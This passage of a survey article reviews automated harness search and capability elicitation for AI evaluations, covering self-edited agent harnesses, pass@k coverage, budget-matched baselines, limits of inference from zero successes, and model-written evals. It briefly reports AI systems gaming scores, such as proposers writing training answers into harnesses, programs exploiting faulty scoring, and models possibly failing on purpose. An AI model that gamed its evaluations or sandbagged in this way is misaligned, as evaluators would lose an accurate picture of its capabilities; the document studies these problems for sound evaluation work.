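No rule determines which harness the proposer revises next. In one search, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of records, while the prompt-search methods the paper surveys gave their proposers at most 30,000 tokens per step.

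The paper tested how much of this material the proposer needs, using a text classification task:

| What the proposer can read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and complete records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

*Accuracy in percent on the search tasks.*

The median harness found with complete records beat the best one found without them. This looks very different from Melcer and colleagues' result for prompts, where even wrong answers in the feedback did little harm. A proposer can guess that step-by-step reasoning will help, but it would have much more trouble guessing that the terminal's internal markers are leaking into the solver's input without seeing them there.

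On held-out classification tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by people. On olympiad math problems, a harness that looked up similar solved problems raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search for the harness. But plain keyword search alone over the same collection raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

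Opus 4.6 was both proposer and solver on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. It reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the strong hand-built harness it extended. The difference is one or two tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final score, so the result is weak evidence of improvement on new tasks.

The log of that search shows that sensible diagnoses were often wrong. The first two candidates fixed apparent bugs and also rewrote the prompt, and both did worse than the starting harness. The proposer noticed that they shared the new prompt, which asked the solver to clean up after itself and led it to delete files it still needed. Removing that prompt recovered most of the loss. Three more repairs to the control code also failed. The seventh candidate, the best up to that point, left the existing code alone and added one command, which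 runs before the solver's first turn and lists the available files, programming languages and package managers.

### One model in both roles

The proposer in *Meta-Harness* works inside Claude Code, a harness built by people. In Xu's experiment, the proposer runs on the harness it edits, so each edit also changes how it works in the next round. Of twelve earlier systems that Xu compares, only three used the same model and the same harness for both roles.

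The starting harness, or seed, is 49 lines of Python. It contains a system prompt of a few sentences, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop that continues until the model replies without using the tool. It doesn't truncate output, set time limits, shorten the history or recover from errors.

Each of the five rounds uses 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover engineering work in a terminal, requests in a simulated phone, questions about old US Treasury bulletins, customer service at a bank, and repairs to large code repositories. The solver tries each task once. The proposer reads the complete records and its own notes from earlier rounds, but gets no summary of the failures or suggestions about where to look.

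The number of lines it may add shrinks from round to round, in the way that training often uses smaller and smaller steps. In round t, counting from 0, the limit is

100 + 200 × (1 + cos(πt/4)),

which gives 500, 441, 300, 159 and 100 lines. Deletions are free. Xu added the limit after early runs without it had piled up rules that fitted only individual tasks. The new harness replaces the old one if it passes a few engineering checks, chiefly that it can complete a run. No step checks whether it scores better.

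| Model | Seed | Production harness | Self-edited harness | Gain over seed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

*Average success in percent on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. The production harness is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models. The self-edited score for GPT-5.6 Sol is the mean of three separate searches.*

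The two stronger models gained about 5 points, and the three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another. GLM-5.3-Flash may not have gained anything. Luna, the weaker GPT model, made its own harness much worse.

For the first three models, the self-edited harness matched the production harness to within about a point. The intervals on those differences extend roughly 2 to 4 points in one direction and 4 to 5 in the other, so either harness could be modestly better. The production harnesses are also weaker baselines than their reputation suggests. Codex beat the 49-line seed by 3.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code beat it by 1.2 with GLM-5.3-Flash, but both intervals include zero. Still, a search took about 9 to 14 hours and cost between $23 and $650, without anyone having to write the code.

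Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that weren't used in the search. It averaged 70.9%, compared with 58.5% for the seed and 71.2% for Codex. Nearly all of the 12.5-point gain over the seed came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about a collection of 100,000 web pages, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. Scores on the other four benchmarks rose by an average of 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The seed had crashed on 65 of the 100 BrowseComp-Plus tasks because broad searches returned more text than the model could accept. With truncated output, the model narrowed its searches and solved 57 of those 65.

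### What the new code did

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the pattern on BrowseComp-Plus holds more widely. Xu compared runs of the same task under the two harnesses and sorted the gains by how the worse run had ended. On the original five benchmarks, about half of Sol's gain came from runs that had crashed and half from runs that had timed out. Runs that had ended with a wrong answer contributed no net gain, so the harness mostly let the model finish work it could already do. For GLM-5.3, by contrast, 3.3 of the 5.3 points gained came from wrong answers that became right. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) examines the separate question of whether gains like these reveal hidden ability or only come from extra attempts, by giving harness evolution and repeated attempts the same budget.

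Within the first two rounds, all four models added output truncation, time limits on commands and some way of shortening the history. All except Luna also added a completion check, because the seed ended the task whenever the model replied without using a tool. In one banking task, GLM-5.3 twice wrote its message to the customer as a plain reply, which the customer would never have received. The check sent the reply back to the model, which then used the messaging tool, and the task succeeded.

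GPT-5.6 Sol went further and built an independent review. It wrote in its notes that a model rechecking its work in the same conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning. The new harness therefore clears the conversation and has the model review the result with only the task and the files. On a question about euro holdings, the first answer was 42,587 million. The reviewer looked up the source again, found that a later bulletin had revised the figures, and changed the answer to the correct 44,174 million.

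### How a model makes its own harness worse

Luna's trouble began in the first round, when it added code to shorten the history. The code always kept the system prompt and the task description but could delete anything else, including the user's request. Without the request, the solver kept inspecting the same environment. Luna treated these long runs as pointless repetition and, over the next three rounds, cut the amount of history kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on the simulated phone, the solver received the user's request and later lost it. Timeouts rose from 6% of all runs to 31%.

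An evaluator who relied on the self-edited harness to elicit Luna's capabilities would put the model at 37%. The same model scores 46% with the seed harness and 55% with Codex. The evaluator can fall back on the seed, but has to score both the seed and the self-edited harness to find out that the seed does better.

Stronger models make such mistakes too. Xu ran two more rounds with GPT-5.6 Sol on a new benchmark, mixing in a few old tasks. The last edit added a rule that ended a task as soon as the agent messaged the user. In some tasks on the simulated phone benchmark, the situation changes after the first message. The old harness had solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks of this type, and the new one solved none. The old tasks mixed into that round included none of this type, so the proposer had no evidence that the rule would do harm.

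The proposer can also overfit when it reads too few records at a time. In exploratory runs with GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated phone alone, Xu kept the total at 120 task runs and varied how many the proposer saw per round. With 12 per round, the training score rose from 31.7% to 55.0%, but the held-out score rose only from 44% to 47%. The proposer had written the text and answers of training tasks into the harness. With 24 per round, the training score reached only 48.3%, but the held-out score reached 54%. Each result comes from a single search, so the exact figures mean little.

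In both of Xu's model families, the stronger model gained more from editing its own harness. A strong model may be better at writing a harness, at using one, or at both. Yang, Zhao and colleagues had a separate agent write the harnesses, so their results bear on how well models use them. Among their small models, the more capable ones gained 48.8% and the less capable ones 15.5%. A model seems to need some minimum ability to benefit much from even a good harness, and more ability to write one.

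### Running a draft before submitting it

Xu's proposer learns what an edit did only after the next round of tasks, if at all. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let the proposer try an edit first. They used two frozen models from the same family, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as proposer and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 as solver, so this is not strictly self-elicitation. But besides changing the solver's harness, the proposer could rewrite its own prompts, notes and tools between rounds, which let it carry forward lessons about how to do its job.

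The tasks were software bugs from public code repositories, with 110 for training, 50 for validation and 108 for the final test. Wang and colleagues started from *Meta-Harness* and added self-editing, or the ability to run a draft on a training task, or both.

| Proposer | Harness chosen by validation | Final harness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| *Meta-Harness* | 39.2 | 35.8 |
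| With self-editing | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| With draft runs | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| With both | 41.1 | 41.1 |

*Test accuracy in percent, averaged over three evaluations, from one search per row.*

With self-editing alone, no round beat the starting harness in validation, so the 31.8% in the middle column is a second measurement of the starting harness, 2 points lower than the first. Differences of that size between other rows could easily be noise. The 9-point gap between the two self-editing searches is more convincing, though each search was run only once.

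In the search without draft runs, the proposer's first harness included code meant to rescue runs that stopped early. This code raised errors in 13 of 50 validation runs, which the proposer found out a round later. It then added a cache that gave the solver out-of-date command output, again without testing it. It eventually wrote a checker that fed the harness invented model replies. This could show that the code ran, but not that the solver did any better. The proposer recorded that it should write less code, and in round 5 it removed nearly everything. In its closing notes, it wrote that similar harnesses scored differently "for reasons I cannot see".

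The proposer with draft runs read the same training records and found similar causes of failure. It tried its first draft on a real task before submitting it, and the harness raised no errors in validation. Later it built a tool that ran the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, and in its notes it began to treat anything it learned from reading records as a guess to be tested. By chance, this search also had a lower baseline to beat, since the identical starting harness solved 17 of the 50 validation tasks here and 20 in the other search. The final harnesses' test scores, 41.1% and 31.8%, do not depend on that difference.

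Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason why rereading the records isn't enough. Suppose a failure has one of two causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, and each needs a different repair. The overlap of a piece of evidence is the sum, over everything one might observe, of the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two causes. It is 1 if the evidence fits both causes equally well and 0 if it settles the question. Let β₀ be the overlap of the existing records. However often the proposer rereads them, its chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

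λ(1 − λ)β₀².

If it runs n new checks with overlaps of at most ρ₁, …, ρₙ, the best possible decision rule errs with a probability of at most

½ × β₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₙ.

If the causes are equally likely and β₀ = 0.9, rereading leaves an error of at least 20%. A check that points to the right cause 90% of the time has an overlap of 0.6, and three independent checks like this bring the best achievable error below 10%. A real proposer will do somewhat worse because it won't always use the evidence well.

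Records from 18 searches suggest that the problem is severe. The proposers named the failing training tasks they expected each edit to fix, and only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next round. In 17 of 170 draft evaluations, the draft fixed a failing task it was aimed at. Submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only the half of all changes that held up when repeated.

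The benefit of self-editing itself is less settled. Wang and colleagues added a fuller set of checking tools to four existing methods. With self-editing, the extended method beat the original in all 16 comparisons, by 0.6 to 10.3 points. Without it, the extended method did worse than the original in 8 of the 16. Yet among the harnesses chosen by validation, the version without self-editing scored higher in five of eight cases. Proposers that edited their own methods included a task that already worked, which could reveal new damage, in 34 of 81 draft evaluations, compared with 2 of 89 for the others.

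### Searches that end below where they started

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* that a larger search does not prevent this damage. They ran *Self-Harness* and *Meta-Harness* on three coding harnesses and four benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-flash in every role and 30 training tasks per benchmark. In 12 of the 24 combinations, the final harness had a lower test score than the starting harness. In the worst case, the score fell from 20.9% to 10.5%. Scores improved in six combinations and tied in the other six.

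With 40 to 72 test tasks, each tried once, a single score can easily be off by 6 or 7 points, so some of these losses are probably chance. But if the methods generally helped, gains should have outnumbered losses. *Self-Harness* could use up to 4,800 training runs and *Meta-Harness* up to 660, so too few trials is not the obvious explanation. The choice of proposer may matter more, because the original *Meta-Harness* experiments used Opus 4.6 as the proposer.

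For each edit, the paper's own method, HarnessLens, picks some test tasks that involve the behaviour the edit should change and others that the edit might break. It then runs the old and new harnesses on all of them, and a model compares the two sets of records without seeing the edit. The edit goes forward only if some improvement and no damage can be traced to it. It must then raise the score on a second, mostly new batch of tasks. The budget was 200 units, counting both task runs and model sessions. HarnessLens improved on the starting harness in seven of twelve pairings and tied in the other five, where it kept the original.

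A higher score was not enough to show that an edit helped. In one search, a candidate gained 50 points on its first batch, but no solved task could be traced to the edit, and HarnessLens rejected it. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues accepted edits on the score alone, only one of three benchmarks improved, whereas all three improved with the full method.

Running a draft is informative in these experiments because the benchmark's own tests decide whether the task succeeded, and the proposer can't edit them. Xu puts the reference answers and grading tests into the environment only after the solver has finished, and scans the records for cheating afterwards. None of these studies tested what happens without the outside score, but Luna's misreading of its own records and the home-made checker in *VERSE* give some idea. On tasks without such tests, a proposer could rely only on its own judgement,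 or another model's, of whether an edit had worked.

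## Whether the gains reveal hidden ability or only more attempts

A higher score after a search has several possible explanations. The model may now reliably solve tasks it used to solve only occasionally, in which case repeated attempts with the old harness would also have revealed the ability. It may solve tasks it never solved before, an ability the evaluator would have missed without the search. Or the new harness may be no better than the old one, and the score may be higher only because the search ran the tasks many times and kept the best results.

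### Measuring reliability and coverage

Researchers separate reliability from coverage by running each task many times and computing pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If the model succeeds on c of n independent runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals 0 if b is larger than a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

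Suppose a model attempts two tasks ten times each, in its original harness and in an optimized one (the numbers are invented).

| Harness | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 30% | 52% | 88% |
| Optimized | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

For the original harness at k = 5, task 1 gives 1 − 6/252 = 0.976 and task 2 gives 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, which average 0.877. The optimized harness always solves task 1 within five attempts but never solves task 2, so it averages 0.5. It is more accurate on a single attempt, but the original harness has higher coverage from two attempts onward. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k gives no information beyond pass@1 when there is only one task. The curves can cross here because the two harnesses distribute their successes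 differently across the tasks.

A more obvious estimate is 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, where c/n is the observed success rate. For task 2 in the original harness, this gives 0.672 instead of 0.778. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this estimate is consistently too low and used the earlier formula, which is correct on average. That formula needs at least k runs. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no estimate from fewer runs can be correct on average, so ten runs per task can't simply be extrapolated to a hundred attempts.

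### Old tasks solved more often, and a few new ones

*Elicitation or Expansion?* applies this measure to harness search. In its title, "elicitation" narrowly means more frequent success on tasks the model already solves sometimes, and "expansion" means success on tasks it didn't solve before. The study used the *Meta-Harness* search method. Claude Opus 5 proposed up to two harnesses in each of 20 rounds, so a stronger model was helping a weaker solver. The study compared the solver in its original harness, the solver in the optimized harness, and a stronger reference in the original harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort.

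On three classification tasks, the solver was GPT-OSS-20B and the reference was GPT-OSS-120B, which has about six times as many parameters.

| Task | Attempts | 20B, original | 20B, optimized | 120B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
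| USPTO (ingredients of a chemical reaction) | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

*Percentage of tasks solved at least once in the given number of attempts.*

On LawBench, the optimized 20B system beats the 120B one by 16 points on a single attempt. The lead disappears at 11 attempts, and at 64 the 20B system is 4 points behind. In its original harness, the 20B model had solved 53 of the 100 test cases at least once. With the optimized harness, it solved 49 of these and 7 others. Its accuracy rose by 25.1 points, and 21.0 of those points came from the 49 cases it had solved with both harnesses. Most of the gain therefore came from ability that an evaluator could have found by running the original harness 64 times and checking the answers.

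Both the seven new cases and the four lost ones still matter to an evaluator. Together the two harnesses solved 60 cases, as many as the larger model, though with twice as many attempts. An evaluator who discards the old harness after a successful search loses the evidence from the four cases that only the old harness solved.

These numbers depend on what varies between attempts. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. For each attempt, the original harness drew new worked examples, while the optimized one rebuilt its memory of the training examples. When the researchers built that memory once and reused it, LawBench coverage fell from 56% to 53%, the same as in the original harness. The net gain of three cases disappeared, but the large rise in accuracy remained.

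Guessing also inflates coverage. The diagnosis task has 22 possible answers, so uniform guessing would be right at least once in 64 attempts about 95% of the time. The 64-attempt scores on that task are therefore almost useless as a measure of medical knowledge. Guessing is a smaller problem on LawBench, where the model has to produce a set of charges without a fixed list of answers.

### When the harness changes what the model can find out

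In the classification tasks, a harness can only rearrange information that the solver already has. The study also used HotpotQA, where the solver searches for documents, and AppWorld, where it writes code to operate simulated apps. In these two tasks, the harness can affect what information the solver receives.

One HotpotQA question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness used its second search to restate the question. In 128 runs it never retrieved the passage about the producer, George Litto, and Qwen3-8B answered that the documents didn't mention a producer. The optimized harness used its second search to look up the name it had found in the first results. It retrieved the passage in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122. Evidently the model could already read and use the passage, but the original harness failed to retrieve it.

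Studies of reinforcement learning show a similar contrast. Earlier work on mathematics problems found that pass@k curves from before and after training converge at large k, which suggests that training mostly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) found that the curves for tool-using agents moved further apart as k grew. Training the same agents on worked solutions reduced their coverage, so practice with the tools seems to have mattered more than exposure to the data.

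Even on the interactive tasks, optimized harnesses helped less with hard problems. On hard HotpotQA questions, the 8B model solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in its original harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% in the optimized ones, while the 32B reference model solved 78.0%. All 40 harnesses from one search stayed below the reference at every number of attempts. Giving hard questions more weight in the search raised accuracy on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the 32B model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The coverage percentages are consistent with a set of only 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap may be just two questions.

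The AppWorld results are stronger evidence that a harness can help a model solve hard tasks it could not solve before. The share of hard tasks solved within 128 attempts rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, and with the best harness the model did as well as it did with high reasoning effort. On HotpotQA, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B with an optimized harness solved 89.0% of all questions within 128 attempts, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness solved 85.3%.

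Apparent gains in ability can also come from habits that suit one benchmark. The harness from the classification search allowed several labels separated by semicolons, which is right for LawBench because a case can involve several charges. When the researchers used it on banking questions that each need one label, it sometimes returned two and failed. Its coverage within 64 attempts was 11 points lower than the original harness's.

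### Giving plain attempts the same budget

A harness search runs tasks many times before it reports a score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* asks what the same number of attempts would achieve without the search. The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks used for *Meta-Harness*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each solved the tasks and edited their own harnesses, so this is self-elicitation in the strict sense. Each method had five attempts per task:

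- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks between rounds.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the model had to judge its own attempts. In the other, the benchmark's tests reported whether an attempt had succeeded.

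| Method | Final answer, no tests | Solved within five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

*Percentage of tasks, averaged over three models and two runs. A single attempt in the initial harness solved 68.2% in the no-test experiment and 67.6% in the other.*

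Without tests, harness evolution ended 0.8 points below a single attempt, a difference of less than one task. Parallel sampling gained 4 points because the model was fairly good at choosing among its own answers. With tests, all the methods found many more solutions, but harness evolution found the fewest. On an average attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks, only 2.1 points more than the initial harness. Having five tries added the other 9.3 points, raising the total to 79.0%. Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6 did not give harness evolution an advantage over plain sampling either.

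The edits help explain this. Most were sensible, but many recorded the fix for a single task. In a database-recovery task, for example, opening the database destroyed the log the model was supposed to repair. Harness scaling added a rule to copy the files before opening anything, and the next attempt passed. A model can often discover such a fix within a single run, so writing it into the harness saves time but doesn't make harder tasks solvable.

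Unlike repeated attempts, a shared harness can be used on new tasks. To test whether the gains carry over, the researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them on 10 and scored them on the other 34. Average accuracy stayed at 63.2%. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 tasks, a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Xu's searches did gain about 5 points on held-out tasks with two models, but they used 300 training tasks and started from a harness that crashed on long outputs, so there may have been more to fix.

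The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player has to work out. Compared with a fixed harness that had the same limit of 2,000 moves, harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, a gain of about 80% for each. Part of that gain came from using fewer moves, since the score for each level depends on the square of the ratio between a human's moves and the model's. The number of levels completed rose by a little under 40%, from 4.5 to 6.2 per game for Opus and from 3.5 to 4.8 for Terra.

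In one game, Terra kept misreading small symbols. When its harness let it edit only its notes, it spent more than 1,300 moves trying combinations on the second level and never passed it. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, allowing for rotations and reflections, and finished all six levels in 256 moves. The ability to write that program was already in the weights, but the notes-only harness didn't let Terra use it.

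The budget on ARC-AGI-3 limited only the number of moves. Opus ran its own tools about 132 times per game and Terra about 197 times, and neither these calls nor the reasoning around them counted toward the limit. Some of the 80% gain may therefore come from extra thinking. On five other games, where the limit was 12 hours of running time including the edits, harness scaling improved scores by 11%. In both experiments each harness was adapted to the game on which it was scored, so the gains show what a model can do with practice on a task, not how well its harness carries over to others.

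### Which budget to match

Comparing methods by number of attempts can be unfair, because a model that reads earlier programs before writing a new one uses far more text per attempt than a model that starts afresh. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this for searches in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. One proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. With equal tokens, and after the researchers removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring, the search beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem where small improvements kept adding up.

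The scoring had serious faults. On a scheduling task, the best program appeared five times better than the baseline because it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. More attempts give a search more chances to find such faults, so an evaluator has to inspect the successes as well as count them.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared automated searches for harnesses with asking the model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. On competition mathematics with GPT-4.1 nano, every harness found with the usual small validation sets did worse on the test than this majority vote. The searches had mostly picked harnesses that scored well in validation by luck. Retesting the best candidates on more runs produced a harness about as good as a vote over ten answers. A majority vote needs no answer key and no proposer,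 so anyone who claims that a search has found hidden ability can easily compare the result against one.

Comparing results at equal token use is the right way to judge whether the search was worth the tokens it used. To find out how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator should instead match the resources of whoever might misuse it. An attacker who can try again and recognise success needs to succeed only once. A model that succeeds 1% of the time looks nearly incapable on an accuracy table, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The guide *model evals for dangerous capabilities* therefore recommends allowing many attempts where the threat calls for it. Pass@1 is more relevant when a failure would alert the defenders, or when the attacker can't tell a working answer from a broken one.

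The choice also affects which harness to keep. In one HotpotQA search, the most accurate candidate did not solve the most questions within 128 attempts. An evaluator worried about persistent attackers should therefore select harnesses by coverage at roughly the number of attempts those attackers could make.

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty separate attempts of a million tokens each would presumably all have failed. AISI therefore recommends plotting the score against the token budget and treating the score as a lower bound while the curve is still rising.

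### What zero successes can show

A model that fails every run of a test may still be able to succeed, but too rarely for the test to detect. If n independent runs all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 128 failures the limit is 2.3%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

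Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, give an example in which the true success rate is known. They built tasks with eight steps that must follow ordering rules, and ran a program that chose the order at random. For one type of task, the program's exact chance of success was 1 in 70, yet it failed all 256 runs. A program with that chance would fail all 256 about 2.5% of the time, so the result is not very surprising in a study with many conditions.

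Failed attempts reveal even less about rarer behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers an evaluator who wants to know whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23%. Cutting the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 6,000 harmless results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators sent.

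Evaluators often break a long dangerous task into milestones and start the model at each one, because full successes would be too rare to observe. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what repeated failure at every milestone implies, using a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, those results are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every milestone.

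If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006%. The chance of finishing then stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the assumption that the agent never does better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points, and the test provides no way to check this.

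These limits apply to one model in one harness. For the question about *Blow Out*, 128 failures correctly indicated that Qwen3-8B would almost never answer it in the original harness. Another thousand runs would have made the evaluator more certain of that, but no more likely to notice that a different search query would raise the success rate to 95%. Extra runs would be just as unhelpful if the model were failing on purpose.

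## When the model writes the tests as well

The searches described so far can change the prompt or the harness but not the tasks, so they can't reveal an ability that none of the tasks requires. An evaluator with a thousand arithmetic problems could find the best arithmetic prompt and never learn that the model can break a certain cipher. People usually choose tasks based on what they expect a model can do, so a surprising ability is especially likely to go untested. When a model writes the tests, the search can change the tasks too.

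### From a few examples to thousands of questions

The approach goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), published with Anthropic. For each trait, researchers wrote a description and a few example questions. A model wrote many more questions in the same style, a separate model call labeled the answer that showed the trait, and crowd workers checked samples. One part of the collection, on risks from advanced AI, has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, and people wrote roughly a third of those questions. Most of the 24,500 ask about inclinations, such as a desire for more power. A few categories come closer to testing ability, such as whether the model can identify how it was built.

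*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 critique, compared questions written by people with questions written by models. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written power-seeking questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average difference was 23 points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The critique also found that the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted. If the 88% came from an inverted key, the correct figure would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

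Some model-written questions had no question text, and others appeared ten or more times. A few gave the answer away by labelling one option "PICK THIS" and the other "DON'T PICK THIS". But the human-written questions weren't clearly better. A judge from a different model family, using a rubric written for the critique, scored them 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

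The critique's own method used newer models, had them write 40 questions at a time to avoid repetition, and discarded any question the judge scored below 7. It also tested whether each question could draw out both answers, by telling GPT-4o mini to respond in the most power-seeking way it could and then in the least. If the model could not do both, the question was probably confusing, mislabelled or so extreme that the model refused to answer. But a prompt-optimization tool widened the range of answers by up to 35 points in some categories, so part of the apparent fault in the questions lay in the prompt. This check works only for inclinations, because telling a model to be as knowledgeable as possible doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

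### Automated Capability Discovery

Perez and colleagues had to name each trait before a model could write questions about it. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let the model choose the subjects too. Their system, ACD, works in rounds:

1. An archive stores every accepted task family, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. The task writer sees the code of one family that the solver passed and summaries of some others.
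2. The task writer proposes a new family as a short Python program. The program contains two tasks, the instructions for the solver and a scoring function, which either checks the answer directly or calls a judge based on GPT-4o.
3. The task writer sees how the solver did, and can fix mistakes or change the difficulty, up to five times.
4. A novelty filter finds the five most similar families in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
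5. The solver makes five attempts, reasoning in steps before it answers. ACD counts a success rate of at least 60% as a pass.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the task writer, solver and judge. It made 5,000 proposals, of which 1,330 passed the filter. A clustering program sorted the accepted proposals into 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each proposal kept. Near the end, the filter still accepted about a fifth of new proposals, so the run had not exhausted what GPT-4o considered new, although a lenient filter would produce the same pattern.

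| Group of tasks | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and social situations | 61 | 100.0 |
| Legal interpretation and drafting | 41 | 100.0 |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95.0 |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5 |
| Logic, language and geometry puzzles | 104 | 70.2 |
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8 |
| All 25 groups | 1,330 | 89 |

*Six of the groups from the GPT-4o run, with the percentage that ACD scored as passed. The total follows from the figures for all 25 groups.*

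GPT-4o passed nearly nine in ten of the tasks it had invented. Its perfect scores were in areas where an answer is hard to mark wrong, and its lowest was in mathematics, where many answers are easy to check.

Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers with experience of language models to check the tasks and the scores. The workers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgements of the answers agreed with ACD's at an F1 score of 0.86. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of ACD's passes that the workers confirmed and the share of the workers' passes that ACD also passed. Overall, ACD passed slightly too many answers.

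Agreement was lower on tasks that the workers rated very difficult. Their estimate of how often GPT-4o succeeded fell steeply as difficulty rose, while ACD's pass rate hardly changed. The workers earned $0.25 per task and averaged $15.79 an hour, so they spent just under a minute on each task on average. That is enough time to notice a confusing instruction, but not to check an advanced proof. Neither set of scores is therefore very reliable on the hardest tasks, where an evaluator would most want to know about an unexpected ability.

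The pass mark can also hide abilities. With five attempts, a pass requires three successes. A solver that succeeds on 20% of attempts would pass only about 6% of the time, so ACD would usually record a failure, even though the solver has a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. ACD also prompts the solver in one fixed way, so a better prompt might fix some of the recorded failures.

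### A success and a failure, looked at closely

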